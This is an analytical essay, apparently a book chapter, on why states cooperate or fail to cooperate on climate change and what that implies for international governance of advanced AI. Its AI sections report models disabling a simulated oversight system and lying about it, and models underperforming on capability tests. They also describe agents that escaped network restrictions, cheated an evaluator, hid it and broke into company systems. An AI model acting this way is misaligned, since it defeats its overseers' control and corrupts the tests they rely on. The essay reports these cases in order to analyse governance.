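The public sometimes cares about relative gains. In an experiment during the US–China trade war, relative gains affected people's opinions of trade even when both countries stood to benefit. But trade experiments cannot show whether people would reject a climate agreement for the same reason, because climate change is a danger both countries share.

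### Did other countries stop when the United States left?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Aklin and Mildenberger tested whether free-riding or distributive conflict better explains climate policy. They took free-riding to imply that governments match other countries' climate policies and do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. If distributive conflict matters more, policy should instead follow the balance of power between those at home who gain from climate policy and those who lose, whatever happens abroad.

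After the United States, then the largest emitter, rejected Kyoto in 2001, Japan and Canada ratified it in 2002, and the EU agreed in 2003 to create its carbon market. If these governments were acting only on condition that others did, they should have slowed down or stopped when the United States left. Several governments had also taxed carbon before there was a binding treaty, starting with Finland in 1990, Norway and Sweden in 1991, and Denmark in 1992. Aklin and Mildenberger conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what others do, and with or without a treaty that deals with free-riding.

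A count of policies can miss changes in how much those policies require, though. Kyoto could take effect only after Annex I countries that had produced 55% of the group's CO2 emissions in 1990 ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36%, so its departure made Japan and Russia almost indispensable. In the months that followed, negotiators let both countries count more of the carbon their forests absorbed towards their targets. Other governments kept the treaty alive partly by weakening it. Canada ratified it but missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew.

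Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) made a more basic objection in *Comment*. They argued that standard models of free-riding imply neither of the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested, so the tests are not evidence for or against those models.

For example, suppose ten equal countries each avoid $10 of damage for every tonne that any of them cuts. Each country's first tonnes cost almost nothing to cut, but the cost per tonne rises by $1 with every million tonnes it cuts. A selfish country stops at 10 million tonnes, because the next tonne would cost it more than the $10 it saves. The group would do best if each country cut 100 million tonnes, because every tonne saves the ten countries $100 in total.

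All ten countries are free-riding, but they all act without a treaty. If one stops cutting emissions, cutting a tonne still saves each of the others $10, so they keep cutting 10 million tonnes each. If each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last, they will cut slightly more to make up for the country that stopped. Steady policies after 2001 are therefore compatible with free-riding.

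Most countries stayed in Kyoto after the United States left, which counts against one explanation of how countries might overcome free-riding. In the repeated game described earlier, countries keep their promises because cheating would end cooperation. If that threat had been holding Kyoto together, the American exit should have led others to leave too.

Aklin and Mildenberger replied the same year with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They have a fair point about the burden of proof. If a theory is compatible with a country doing more, less or the same when others stop, its supporters need some other observation that could prove it wrong.

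A small country receives a tiny share of the benefit from its own emissions cuts, so a selfish one should do almost nothing. Suppose a tonne of CO2 does $200 of damage and Sweden suffers 0.5% of it, roughly its share of the world economy. Sweden then saves $1 by cutting a tonne, yet its carbon tax is more than $100 a tonne. The tax also raises revenue, and Sweden long gave its industry lower rates, but these facts can hardly explain a hundredfold difference. Swedish voters and politicians evidently wanted to do more than narrow national self-interest would justify.

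Many models assume that each country does less when others do more. Melnick distinguishes this from the claim that countries do too little, which nobody can test without estimating how much would be best for the world. His data on climate laws in 199 countries and the EU count against the assumption on average, but they do not rule out that countries do too little. He also finds that countries have stricter policies when their citizens give climate change a higher priority, as one would expect if domestic politics matters.

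### Do voters insist that other countries act too?

In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz studied opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for making cuts in fossil fuel use depend on whether other countries did the same. People were more willing to pressure polluters through measures such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially against those breaking a treaty. In 2013 surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, about six in ten Americans said their country should cut its emissions regardless of what others did.

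Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve's experiment, described earlier, seems to point the other way, because people in all four countries preferred agreements with more members. They also preferred agreements with a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. More recent experiments in the same countries again found that voters are more willing to support costly policies when other countries adopt them, partly because they expect joint action to work better and think it fairer.

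These findings can be reconciled because the researchers asked different questions. Tingley and Tomz asked roughly whether foreign inaction justifies inaction at home, while Bechtel and Scheve asked which of two agreements people liked better. Someone can prefer an agreement with 160 members to one with 20 and still want their country to act if the larger agreement fails.

Results from the two largest emitters are similarly mixed. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?* reports strong support in China for climate policy that does not depend on other countries, even after years of official rhetoric about reciprocity. In *Domestic provision of global public goods*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (2022) ran experiments in China and the United States and found that other countries' behaviour affects support for climate policy only under some conditions.

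Governments often make their pledges conditional in the hope of getting more from others. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, tested this tactic with three experiments in ten major emitting countries:

- **Foreign support for ambition:** Only unconditional pledges made people in other countries more willing to support ambitious policies.
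- **Foreign support for aid:** A country that asked for money and technology in return for further cuts won support abroad only if it also made an ambitious unconditional pledge.
- **Support at home:** In most countries, people favoured making part of their own pledge conditional only if the unconditional part was at least the average cut needed to prevent dangerous warming.

The American offer at Copenhagen and the EU's higher target were both conditional. If publics in 2009 resembled those in the experiments, these conditions would have done little to win over foreign voters. Aklin and colleagues think conditional pledges are better suited to building support at home.

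Surveys probably understate the resistance governments face, because people can agree with a policy in a survey without giving anything up. Surveys also count a coal miner and an office worker equally, although the miner has far more reason to write to a senator or change parties over the issue.

### What do people do when a policy would wipe out their wealth?

Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, group people by the assets they hold. Some hold assets that cause warming and lose value under climate policy, such as oil fields, cattle farms and the skills of a coal miner. Others hold assets that lose value as the climate warms, such as beach houses and fisheries. Colgan and his colleagues call the conflict between these groups "existential" when something central to one side could disappear.

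Wealth also buys political influence. An oil company whose reserves lose value has less to spend on lobbying and matters less to the government's budget. Climate policies can therefore make later policies easier to pass, while each successful delay leaves opponents richer and stronger. When Colgan and his colleagues wrote, the five largest private oil companies were spending more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying.

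The theory explains why a country would obstruct climate action much better than free-riding does. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the IPCC's report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free-rider benefits when other countries cut emissions, even if it makes no cuts itself. Saudi Arabia would sell less oil if other countries burned less, so it had a reason to obstruct cuts everywhere.

Owners are likely to resist more strongly when they have fewer alternatives, and the owner of a coal mine has fewer than DuPont had. Selling the mine does not remove the opposition, because the new owner has the same reason to protect the mine.

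Compensation can reduce opposition at home. Colgan and his colleagues compare climate policy to the abolition of slavery. Britain paid slave owners for their losses, while in the United States bargaining failed and civil war followed. Germany's 2020 plan to close its coal power stations by 2038 promised €4.35 billion to operators of lignite plants and up to €40 billion to coal regions. Few governments can afford to compensate a whole oil industry in this way.

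Many people own both kinds of asset, as the three authors acknowledge, and a pension fund may hold both oil shares and coastal property. The theory also does little to explain why some voters oppose climate policy when it threatens nothing they own. Party loyalty and distrust of scientists probably explain more of their opposition.

### Why is it so hard to separate the explanations?

A company that would oppose any limit on its emissions has good reason to talk about China. Saying that a policy will reduce its profits persuades few people, but saying that the policy will help China and won't stop warming appeals to trade unions, nationalists and even environmentalists. American electric utilities helped press for equal treatment of developing countries, although they faced almost no foreign competition. Aklin and Mildenberger therefore argue that theories of free-riding and distributive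 conflict often predict the same behaviour.

Free-riding can also strengthen opponents at home. A climate policy might cost a country's coal owners $40 billion and prevent $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over ten countries. If one country acts alone, its citizens gain only $10 billion, too little to compensate the owners. If all ten adopt the same policy, each country's citizens gain $100 billion, enough to pay their coal owners $40 billion and still be $60 billion better off. A government that refuses to act alone may be responding to coal owners or to the risk of free-riding. If it still refuses when all ten would act and the owners would be compensated, free-riding is a much less likely explanation.

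Changes of government provide clearer evidence, because they alter domestic politics while the climate and foreign competitors stay much the same. Australia refused to ratify Kyoto under Prime Minister John Howard, then ratified it in December 2007, within days of his successor taking office, although the United States was still outside the treaty and China still had no target. Australia's lenient target made ratifying fairly cheap, but it had been just as lenient under Howard. The United States has likewise left, rejoined and left the Paris Agreement again as the presidency changed parties.

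Policies that barely affect foreign competition also help separate these explanations. In 2018, France cancelled a planned rise in fuel taxes after the "yellow vest" protests, which began among drivers who were not competing with Chinese firms. In 2019, Ecuador's president restored fuel subsidies after less than two weeks of unrest. Ending those subsidies would have saved the government money whatever other countries did, so the hope of free-riding cannot explain why it restored them.

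The table shows which observations each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Observation | Relative gains | Free-riding | Distributive conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries do less than would be best for the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policy reverses when a new party takes power | No | No | Yes |
| Sweden taxes carbon heavily | No | No | Yes, if supporters are strong |
| Saudi Arabia obstructs other countries' cuts | No | No | Yes |
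| The United States taxes Chinese electric cars far more than allies' cars | Yes | No | Yes |

Distributive conflict fits every row, which is partly a reason for caution. Almost any policy benefits someone at home, so it is easy to identify the winners afterwards and credit them with the result. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure each group's stake and influence before a vote and then predict the outcome.

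Opposition at home is still the best explanation for differences between countries and for sudden changes within them. The incentive to free-ride is constant, so it cannot explain a reversal, but it can reduce effort everywhere and remains a plausible reason why even committed governments do too little. The evidence that fear of a rival's power blocked limits on emissions is much weaker. It would be stronger if people in surveys or negotiations rejected a climate deal with China but accepted one with an ally that had identical costs and benefits.

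### Would a greater danger have changed the outcome?

If free-riding was the main obstacle, a greater danger would have produced more action but not solved the problem. In the example with ten countries, doubling the damage from each tonne doubles what each country cuts, from 10 to 20 million tonnes. But the cut each country should make for the good of the group also doubles, from 100 to 200 million. Each country still makes only a tenth of that cut, and the shortfall in tonnes is twice as large. A catastrophe beyond a known threshold would be different, because each country could see that its own failure to cut might bring on the disaster.

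If governments mainly feared their rivals, whether a shared catastrophe could unite them depends on who would suffer. *The Realist Case for Climate Change Cooperation*, from the Center for American Progress, compares climate change to a hostile state and argues that the benefits of uniting against it now outweigh any gap in gains. This argument is strongest if the danger threatens everyone about equally. Suppose warming would do 4 units of damage to one state and 10 to its rival. Under Grieco's formula, the first state values that outcome at −4 + 6k, so if k is above two-thirds, it would count the catastrophe as a gain. There is little sign that any government reasons this way about the climate, but a greater danger need not unite rivals if one expects to suffer less than the other.

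If opposition at home was decisive, the response to climate change depends on whom the danger hits and how soon. Severe harm to people with political influence would strengthen the supporters of climate policy. But a greater danger would also call for faster emissions cuts, which would threaten more oil fields and coal mines and give their owners more reason to fight.

Louisiana stands to lose from both climate change and a shift away from fossil fuels. It has lost roughly 5,000 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, partly to rising seas, and it depends heavily on oil and gas. Both of its senators voted against the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. They may have been protecting the oil industry or following their party. They could also have argued, correctly, that American cuts alone would do little to save Louisiana's coast.

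## Is the danger from AI like the danger from climate change?

Governments' response to climate change depended partly on how soon they expected harm, how sure they were of it, and who would suffer. Advanced AI differs on all three points, and some of the differences should make cooperation easier.

The debate is mostly about general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, which can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts its risks into three groups. People may misuse AI, for example to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. The systems may malfunction, and in the extreme case humans may lose control of them. Widespread use may do harm even when the systems work as intended, for example by putting people out of work.

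Climate change also harms people in many ways, but every tonne of CO2 avoided slightly reduces all of those harms. Most AI safety measures are narrower. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, for example, may make a pandemic less likely, but it does not save translators' jobs. "AI risk" therefore covers several separate dangers, and a government may want an agreement on only one of them.

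### How much warning would there be?

Warming builds up over decades, and scientists measured it long before the worst harm. Governments wasted much of that time, and they may have far less time to respond to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to 财联社's *联合国专家组警告：AI发展速度已超越科学认知和监管能力* (2026), a UN panel puts the doubling time for task complexity at four to seven months.

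The climate talks from the Berlin Mandate to Kyoto took 32 months. If AI kept improving at these rates during talks of the same length, it could handle tasks 24 to 256 times as demanding by the end, and the resulting treaty might cover systems that nobody uses any more.

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose the chance to act. The ozone hole, by contrast, alarmed governments while they could still reverse the damage.

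AI might provide a similar warning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then.

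Some forecasters expected events like these to push governments into protective rules before anything far worse happened. But the causes they mentioned most were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Governments would learn from a blackout that careless use of AI is dangerous, but they would not learn much about whether they could lose control of a more capable system.

Speed does have one political advantage, because a leader who prevents an AI disaster in the 2030s protects today's voters, while cutting emissions mostly protects people who cannot yet vote. Discounting also shrinks nearer harm much less than distant harm. At 5% a year, a dollar of harm ten years away still counts as 61 cents today.

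In a repeated game, the threat of ending cooperation can deter cheating. Speed also weakens this threat, because if one violation could be decisive, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

### How strong is the evidence?

Climate science rests on measured physics and a long record of temperatures and CO2. Perlo (2025) writes in *After Paris* that there has been a very strong international consensus since 2001 that humans are responsible for warming. The case for an AI catastrophe rests on forecasts, tests of AI models and a few incidents. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence uneven. It is robust for harms such as AI-generated fakes, but for the dangers of future systems it consists largely of theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

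In one laboratory test, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In other tests, models scored lower than usual on measures of dangerous abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Scientists can measure global warming without changing it, but a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A reassuring result could therefore mean that the model is safe or that the test failed.

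The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* describes one of the clearest real incidents so far. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

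In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and led the International AI Safety Report, said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty as reassurance.

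In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame the company. They accuse the panel of treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglecting legal liability. The panel partly agrees, since it considers the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson.

This dispute matters for diplomacy. A country can make its own companies liable without other countries' agreement. But if current training methods produce misaligned agents wherever companies use them, a country's strict rules will not protect it from agents built elsewhere. The panel adds that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which gives even rivals a reason to share reports.

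### How far do experts agree?

Bengio and colleagues find that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but they used only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the OpenAI incident.

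Chinese and Western experts do not seem to be on opposite sides. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai praised the UN panel's July report for the strong consensus among experts from different countries on several core issues. Governments may be further apart, since the International AI Safety Report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated its advisers.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people, within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

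| Progress by 2030 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI, leaving about a third for all other causes combined, including climate change.

Medians hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the same panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

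MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* looks much more alarming. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* dates to late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%.

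Much of the contrast comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT researchers counted $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, which is a far lower threshold than 800 million deaths. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

Experts and superforecasters seem to agree less about more severe harms. They gave similar odds of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage (62% and 70%), although the public gave 35%. In an earlier tournament by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was about 3% among AI experts and 0.4% among superforecasters.

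Governments would also face uncertainty about where the threshold lies, which caused cooperation to collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 blog essay, points out that nobody knows how capable AI must be before it could escape human control. Under Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a large enough loss sustains cooperation even when the range of possible thresholds is wide, and extinction is the largest possible loss. But AI researchers have no agreed unit for expressing that range, whereas climate scientists can use parts per million of CO2.

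### Who would be harmed?

Climate change does the most harm to poorer people and later generations, who have little influence over the largest emitters. Loss of control of AI could kill everyone, including the leaders who decided to take the risk. In Grieco's formula, concern about relative gains matters only when one state gains or loses more than its rival, so it has no effect on how a state values a disaster that harms both equally. Loss of control therefore gives rivals the best reason to cooperate, provided both believe the danger is real.

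Governments are more divided over misuse. They share an interest in stopping terrorists from developing a pathogen that could spread to every country, but less of an interest in preventing hacking. State-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and a government that wants protection from such attacks may also want to carry them out.

Job losses would fall unevenly within countries as well as between them. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40% in emerging ones. Unlike with climate change, rich countries may therefore face the disruption first. But according to another study, AI will add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones.

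So far, studies in Denmark and the United States have found that AI has had no effect on total employment, while others have found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to it. If the losses grow, they will set workers against the owners of AI companies in the same country. That would be a distributive conflict like the one over coal, and a treaty with China would do little to settle it.

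Most of the people at greatest risk from AI cannot reduce that risk themselves. The experts in MIT's survey considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible. According to 财联社, the UN panel also found that many countries depend on AI that they can neither fully understand nor control. These countries resemble small island states, which cannot limit the emissions that threaten them.

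### Are AI companies organising doubt?

Some of the people who developed AI have warned publicly about it. The fossil fuel industry produced no close parallel, and oil companies publicly questioned a danger that their own scientists had described. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google that month and warned of the dangers. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reports that an engineer who left Google DeepMind in July 2026 said it might already be "too late to avoid" AI eradicating humanity.

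Some people in the industry dismiss the danger. Perlo quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called claims of an existential threat "complete B.S." But LeCun has argued this openly for years, and his view is a sincere disagreement rather than part of an organised campaign to spread doubt.

Companies have put more effort into opposing particular rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress in 2023 to create an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that argues that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that wants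 stronger safeguards. The spending on Leading the Future looks more like the industry campaign about Kyoto's cost and fairness than the campaign against climate science.

It is too early to conclude that no AI company is hiding what it knows. Historians learned what the oil companies knew largely from internal documents, and most of the AI companies' internal documents are still private. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that AI companies had substantial non-public information about risks and only weak obligations to share it.

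Critics also distrust the warnings about AI. Talk of extinction makes AI companies' products sound powerful, so these companies might gain by playing up the danger, whereas oil companies gained by playing down the danger of climate change. Tucker and colleagues also think that a focus on loss of control draws attention away from companies' legal liability. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed.

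Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely, which is hard to explain by commercial motives. But governments have reason to wonder whether executives mean it when they warn of extinction while building ever more capable models.

### What do writers take from the climate case?

Perlo argues that governments should start negotiating binding AI agreements before scientists agree, as they did on climate in Berlin in 1995. The climate record only partly supports this advice. Starting early also entrenched a division between rich and developing countries that became a major obstacle as China grew. The ozone negotiators also acted on incomplete evidence, but they wrote a treaty that governments could tighten, and did tighten within three years.

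Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues for a broad AI treaty as a symbol that diplomacy is possible, but concedes that the Paris model lets countries promise too little. It notes that most experts who compare AI with climate change would prefer a scientific body like the IPCC. Such a body could narrow the disagreement over evidence, but the IPCC's growing confidence did not keep the United States in climate agreements.

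Second Thoughts recommends patience, a broad coalition and early victories, however small. That advice suits a problem that unfolds over decades, but Second Thoughts also predicts that AI will move faster than climate change, possibly much faster.

These writers also describe where the comparison misleads. Perlo points out that a few countries control the most advanced computing, while every country emits greenhouse gases. Perlo adds that disputes over China's status in climate talks never involved the same national security fears. Harvard International Review suggests that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI.

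Second Thoughts points out that clean energy can now beat fossil fuels on price, but safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI. This may be the difference that most weakens the comparison, and the essay suggests that limits on nuclear weapons may be a better model in this respect. Customers will pay for a system that does its job reliably, but they have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a rare catastrophe.

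Second Thoughts also calls the cost of AI safety trivial next to the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system. That may be true of safety research, but the comparison leaves out what a country would give up by slowing its AI development.

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Effect on cooperation, compared with climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Harm builds over decades | Harm could be abrupt and soon | Mixed: leaders have more at stake personally but less time to negotiate |
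| Evidence | Measured physics and a long record | Forecasts, tests and a few incidents | Less likely: governments can more easily doubt the danger |
| Who suffers from the worst case | Mostly poorer and later people | Everyone, if humans lose control | Likelier: neither rival expects to come out ahead |
| Misuse | No close equivalent | Terrorists, criminals and states | Likelier on pathogens, less likely on hacking |
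| Job losses | Caused mainly by the remedy | Caused by the technology itself | Little effect: mostly a conflict within countries |
| Industry's public position | Long cast doubt on the danger | Leaders warn of it but resist some rules | Likelier: the warnings come from insiders, though their conduct weakens the message |
| Safer technology | Often cheaper | Unlikely to be cheaper | Less likely: self-interest does less of the work |

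## Is competition over AI harder to set aside than competition over carbon?

Safe AI is unlikely to become cheaper than unsafe AI, so a government that limits AI will probably have to give something up. Most of the cost of a carbon limit falls on a few industries. A limit on the most capable AI systems could also leave a country with less military power, weaker intelligence capabilities and slower growth, and a rival that kept going would gain on it in all three.

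### What would a country give up?

An AI model that finds flaws in a company's software can also help an army break into a rival's networks. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

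More capable AI could raise the stakes much further. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* considers a future system whose cyberattacks could disable another country's nuclear deterrent. China would have reason to see an American project to build such a system as a threat to its existence. Nobody knows whether AI could give a country this advantage, but a government may not want to let its rival try to gain it.

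Growth matters too. If AI adds one percentage point to a rival's annual growth, the rival's economy will be about 10% larger after ten years than it would have been otherwise, and if AI adds five points, about 60% larger. The worst official forecast of Kyoto's effect was a loss of 4.2% of GDP, most of it temporary.

A looser AI limit could give China better weapons directly, not just extra income. By Powell's reasoning, k in Grieco's formula (the weight a state puts on the gap in payoffs) should therefore be higher for AI than for carbon.

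American chip policy suggests that competition over AI is harder to set aside. American companies may sell their best AI chips to many allies, but Bessent said that the most advanced chip China can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200. The US government is giving up profitable sales because of who the buyer is. This is clearer evidence of concern about relative gains than most climate policy is.

### How dangerous must AI be before racing stops paying?

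Suppose two states can each hold back on advanced AI or race to build it. If both hold back, both get 0. If either races, there is a probability q that humans lose control of AI, in which case both states lose 90 regardless of who leads. If humans keep control, a state that races alone gains 10 and the other loses 10, but if both race, neither gains a lead.

A state that races while the other holds back gets, on average,

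10(1 − q) − 90q

This is below zero if q is more than 10%. Each state then prefers to hold back if the other does, as in an assurance game. If q is below 10%, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other state is already racing, a state is never better off holding back, because the danger is there anyway.

Concern about relative gains raises the limit. A state that races alone and keeps control ends up 20 ahead, so under Grieco's formula it holds back only if

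90q ≥ (10 + 20k)(1 − q)

The last column of the table shows how confident a state must be that its rival is holding back before it does the same.

| k | Danger at which racing alone stops paying | Confidence needed if q is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 52% |
| 1 | 25% | 78% |
| 2 | 36% | Even certainty is not enough |

The payoffs are invented, and different ones would change the limits. If losing control meant a loss of 990 instead of 90, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at a danger of 1% when k is 0. Two governments could therefore agree on the structure of the game but disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how likely or how bad a loss of control would be.

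### Is mutual restraint the rational choice?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that competition over AI is harder to set aside than competition over carbon. They conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) is the rational choice for the United States and China. In the sequel, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain, verify and audit frontier development.

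*The Selfish Moratorium* contests a common view in Washington. It quotes a writer at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who said a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The essay summarises a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, who find that under some conditions self-interest favours a moratorium over racing. A 2026 commentary in Fortune likewise compares AI to a stag hunt, in which the prize is avoiding mistakes such as a reckless use of AI in a conflict.

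In the example above, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds when the danger is above the limit and each side has enough confidence in the other, but neither condition is certain. A government might set q at 5%, the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress. It would then race if the loss were 90, but would have a reason to hold back if the loss were 990 and k were below about 2.1.

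How close the race is may also matter. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer two powers are, the more sense a truce makes, because a truce lets both reach transformative AI at about the same time and preserves the balance of power. By the same logic, a country that thinks it is far ahead has less reason to stop. Bessent said China's own chips were "probably many years behind".

Leicht and Roberts and colleagues wrote before Martin and Kelly, but their doubts apply to the same proposal. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes three main objections to treaties that governments would conclude before advanced AI causes a crisis:

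- **Incentives:** The United States could regulate its own AI companies without a treaty and wants little from other countries on AI.
- **Cost of checking:** Verification would expose secrets that both powers guard closely.
- **Timing:** Governments disagree about how important AI is, and will change their minds during any long negotiation. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on a marginal issue and nearly failed once AI became politically important.

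The objection about incentives is the weakest, because American law can make American systems safer but cannot protect Americans from a Chinese system that escapes control. The timing objection is stronger, although the ozone negotiators partly dealt with it by writing a treaty that governments could tighten later.

Leicht instead expects narrow deals made in reaction to events. The great naval powers limited their fleets in 1922 only after Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships. Reactive deals could help after a cyberattack, but they would come too late if the first serious loss of control over AI could not be reversed.

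In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts and colleagues argued that competition between states makes agreement difficult and that international institutions are often too dysfunctional to carry out what states do agree. They therefore preferred strengthening existing bodies to creating a powerful new one. Showing that restraint is rational does not solve the institutional problem, because two governments may both want a deal and still lack an institution that either trusts to run it.

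### Does it help that so few countries lead?

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI models, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the frontier.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. Governments that want to control AI can start with these companies, much as the ozone negotiators could start with a few dozen chemical producers.

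Because AI has only a few leaders, talks would be simpler than climate talks, but each side would have more reason to watch what the other gained. AI is close to Snidal's two-state case, in which relative gains matter most.

### Would AI development move abroad?

AI customers can switch suppliers much faster than steel buyers can, often by changing a line of code. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. No American limit on development caused this shift, so it was not leakage, but it shows how quickly customers could leave if such a limit gave them a reason to.

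Leakage could also do more harm with AI than with carbon, because the risk depends on who takes over the work. Suppose a limit stops a careful company with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and a careless one with a 3% chance takes its place. The risk triples, which corresponds to a leakage rate of 300%.

A frontier AI developer cannot easily move to a country without advanced chips. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to these chips, including through overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. But restricting chips works only before a model exists. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can stop it at the border or charge a tariff on it.

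### Can anyone check what a data centre is doing?

Developers train a frontier model by running huge numbers of chips for weeks or months. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, need about 140 megawatts including cooling, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can find a data center that size more easily than they can measure a country's CO2 emissions, but they cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

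The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model it is working on.
2. Developers keep records that show how they trained their models.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with those records.
4. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

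Random checks can be effective even with small samples. If a forbidden training run uses 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the run uses only 0.1%, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Inspectors draw these samples from a register of chips, so they would miss smuggled chips that aren't on it.

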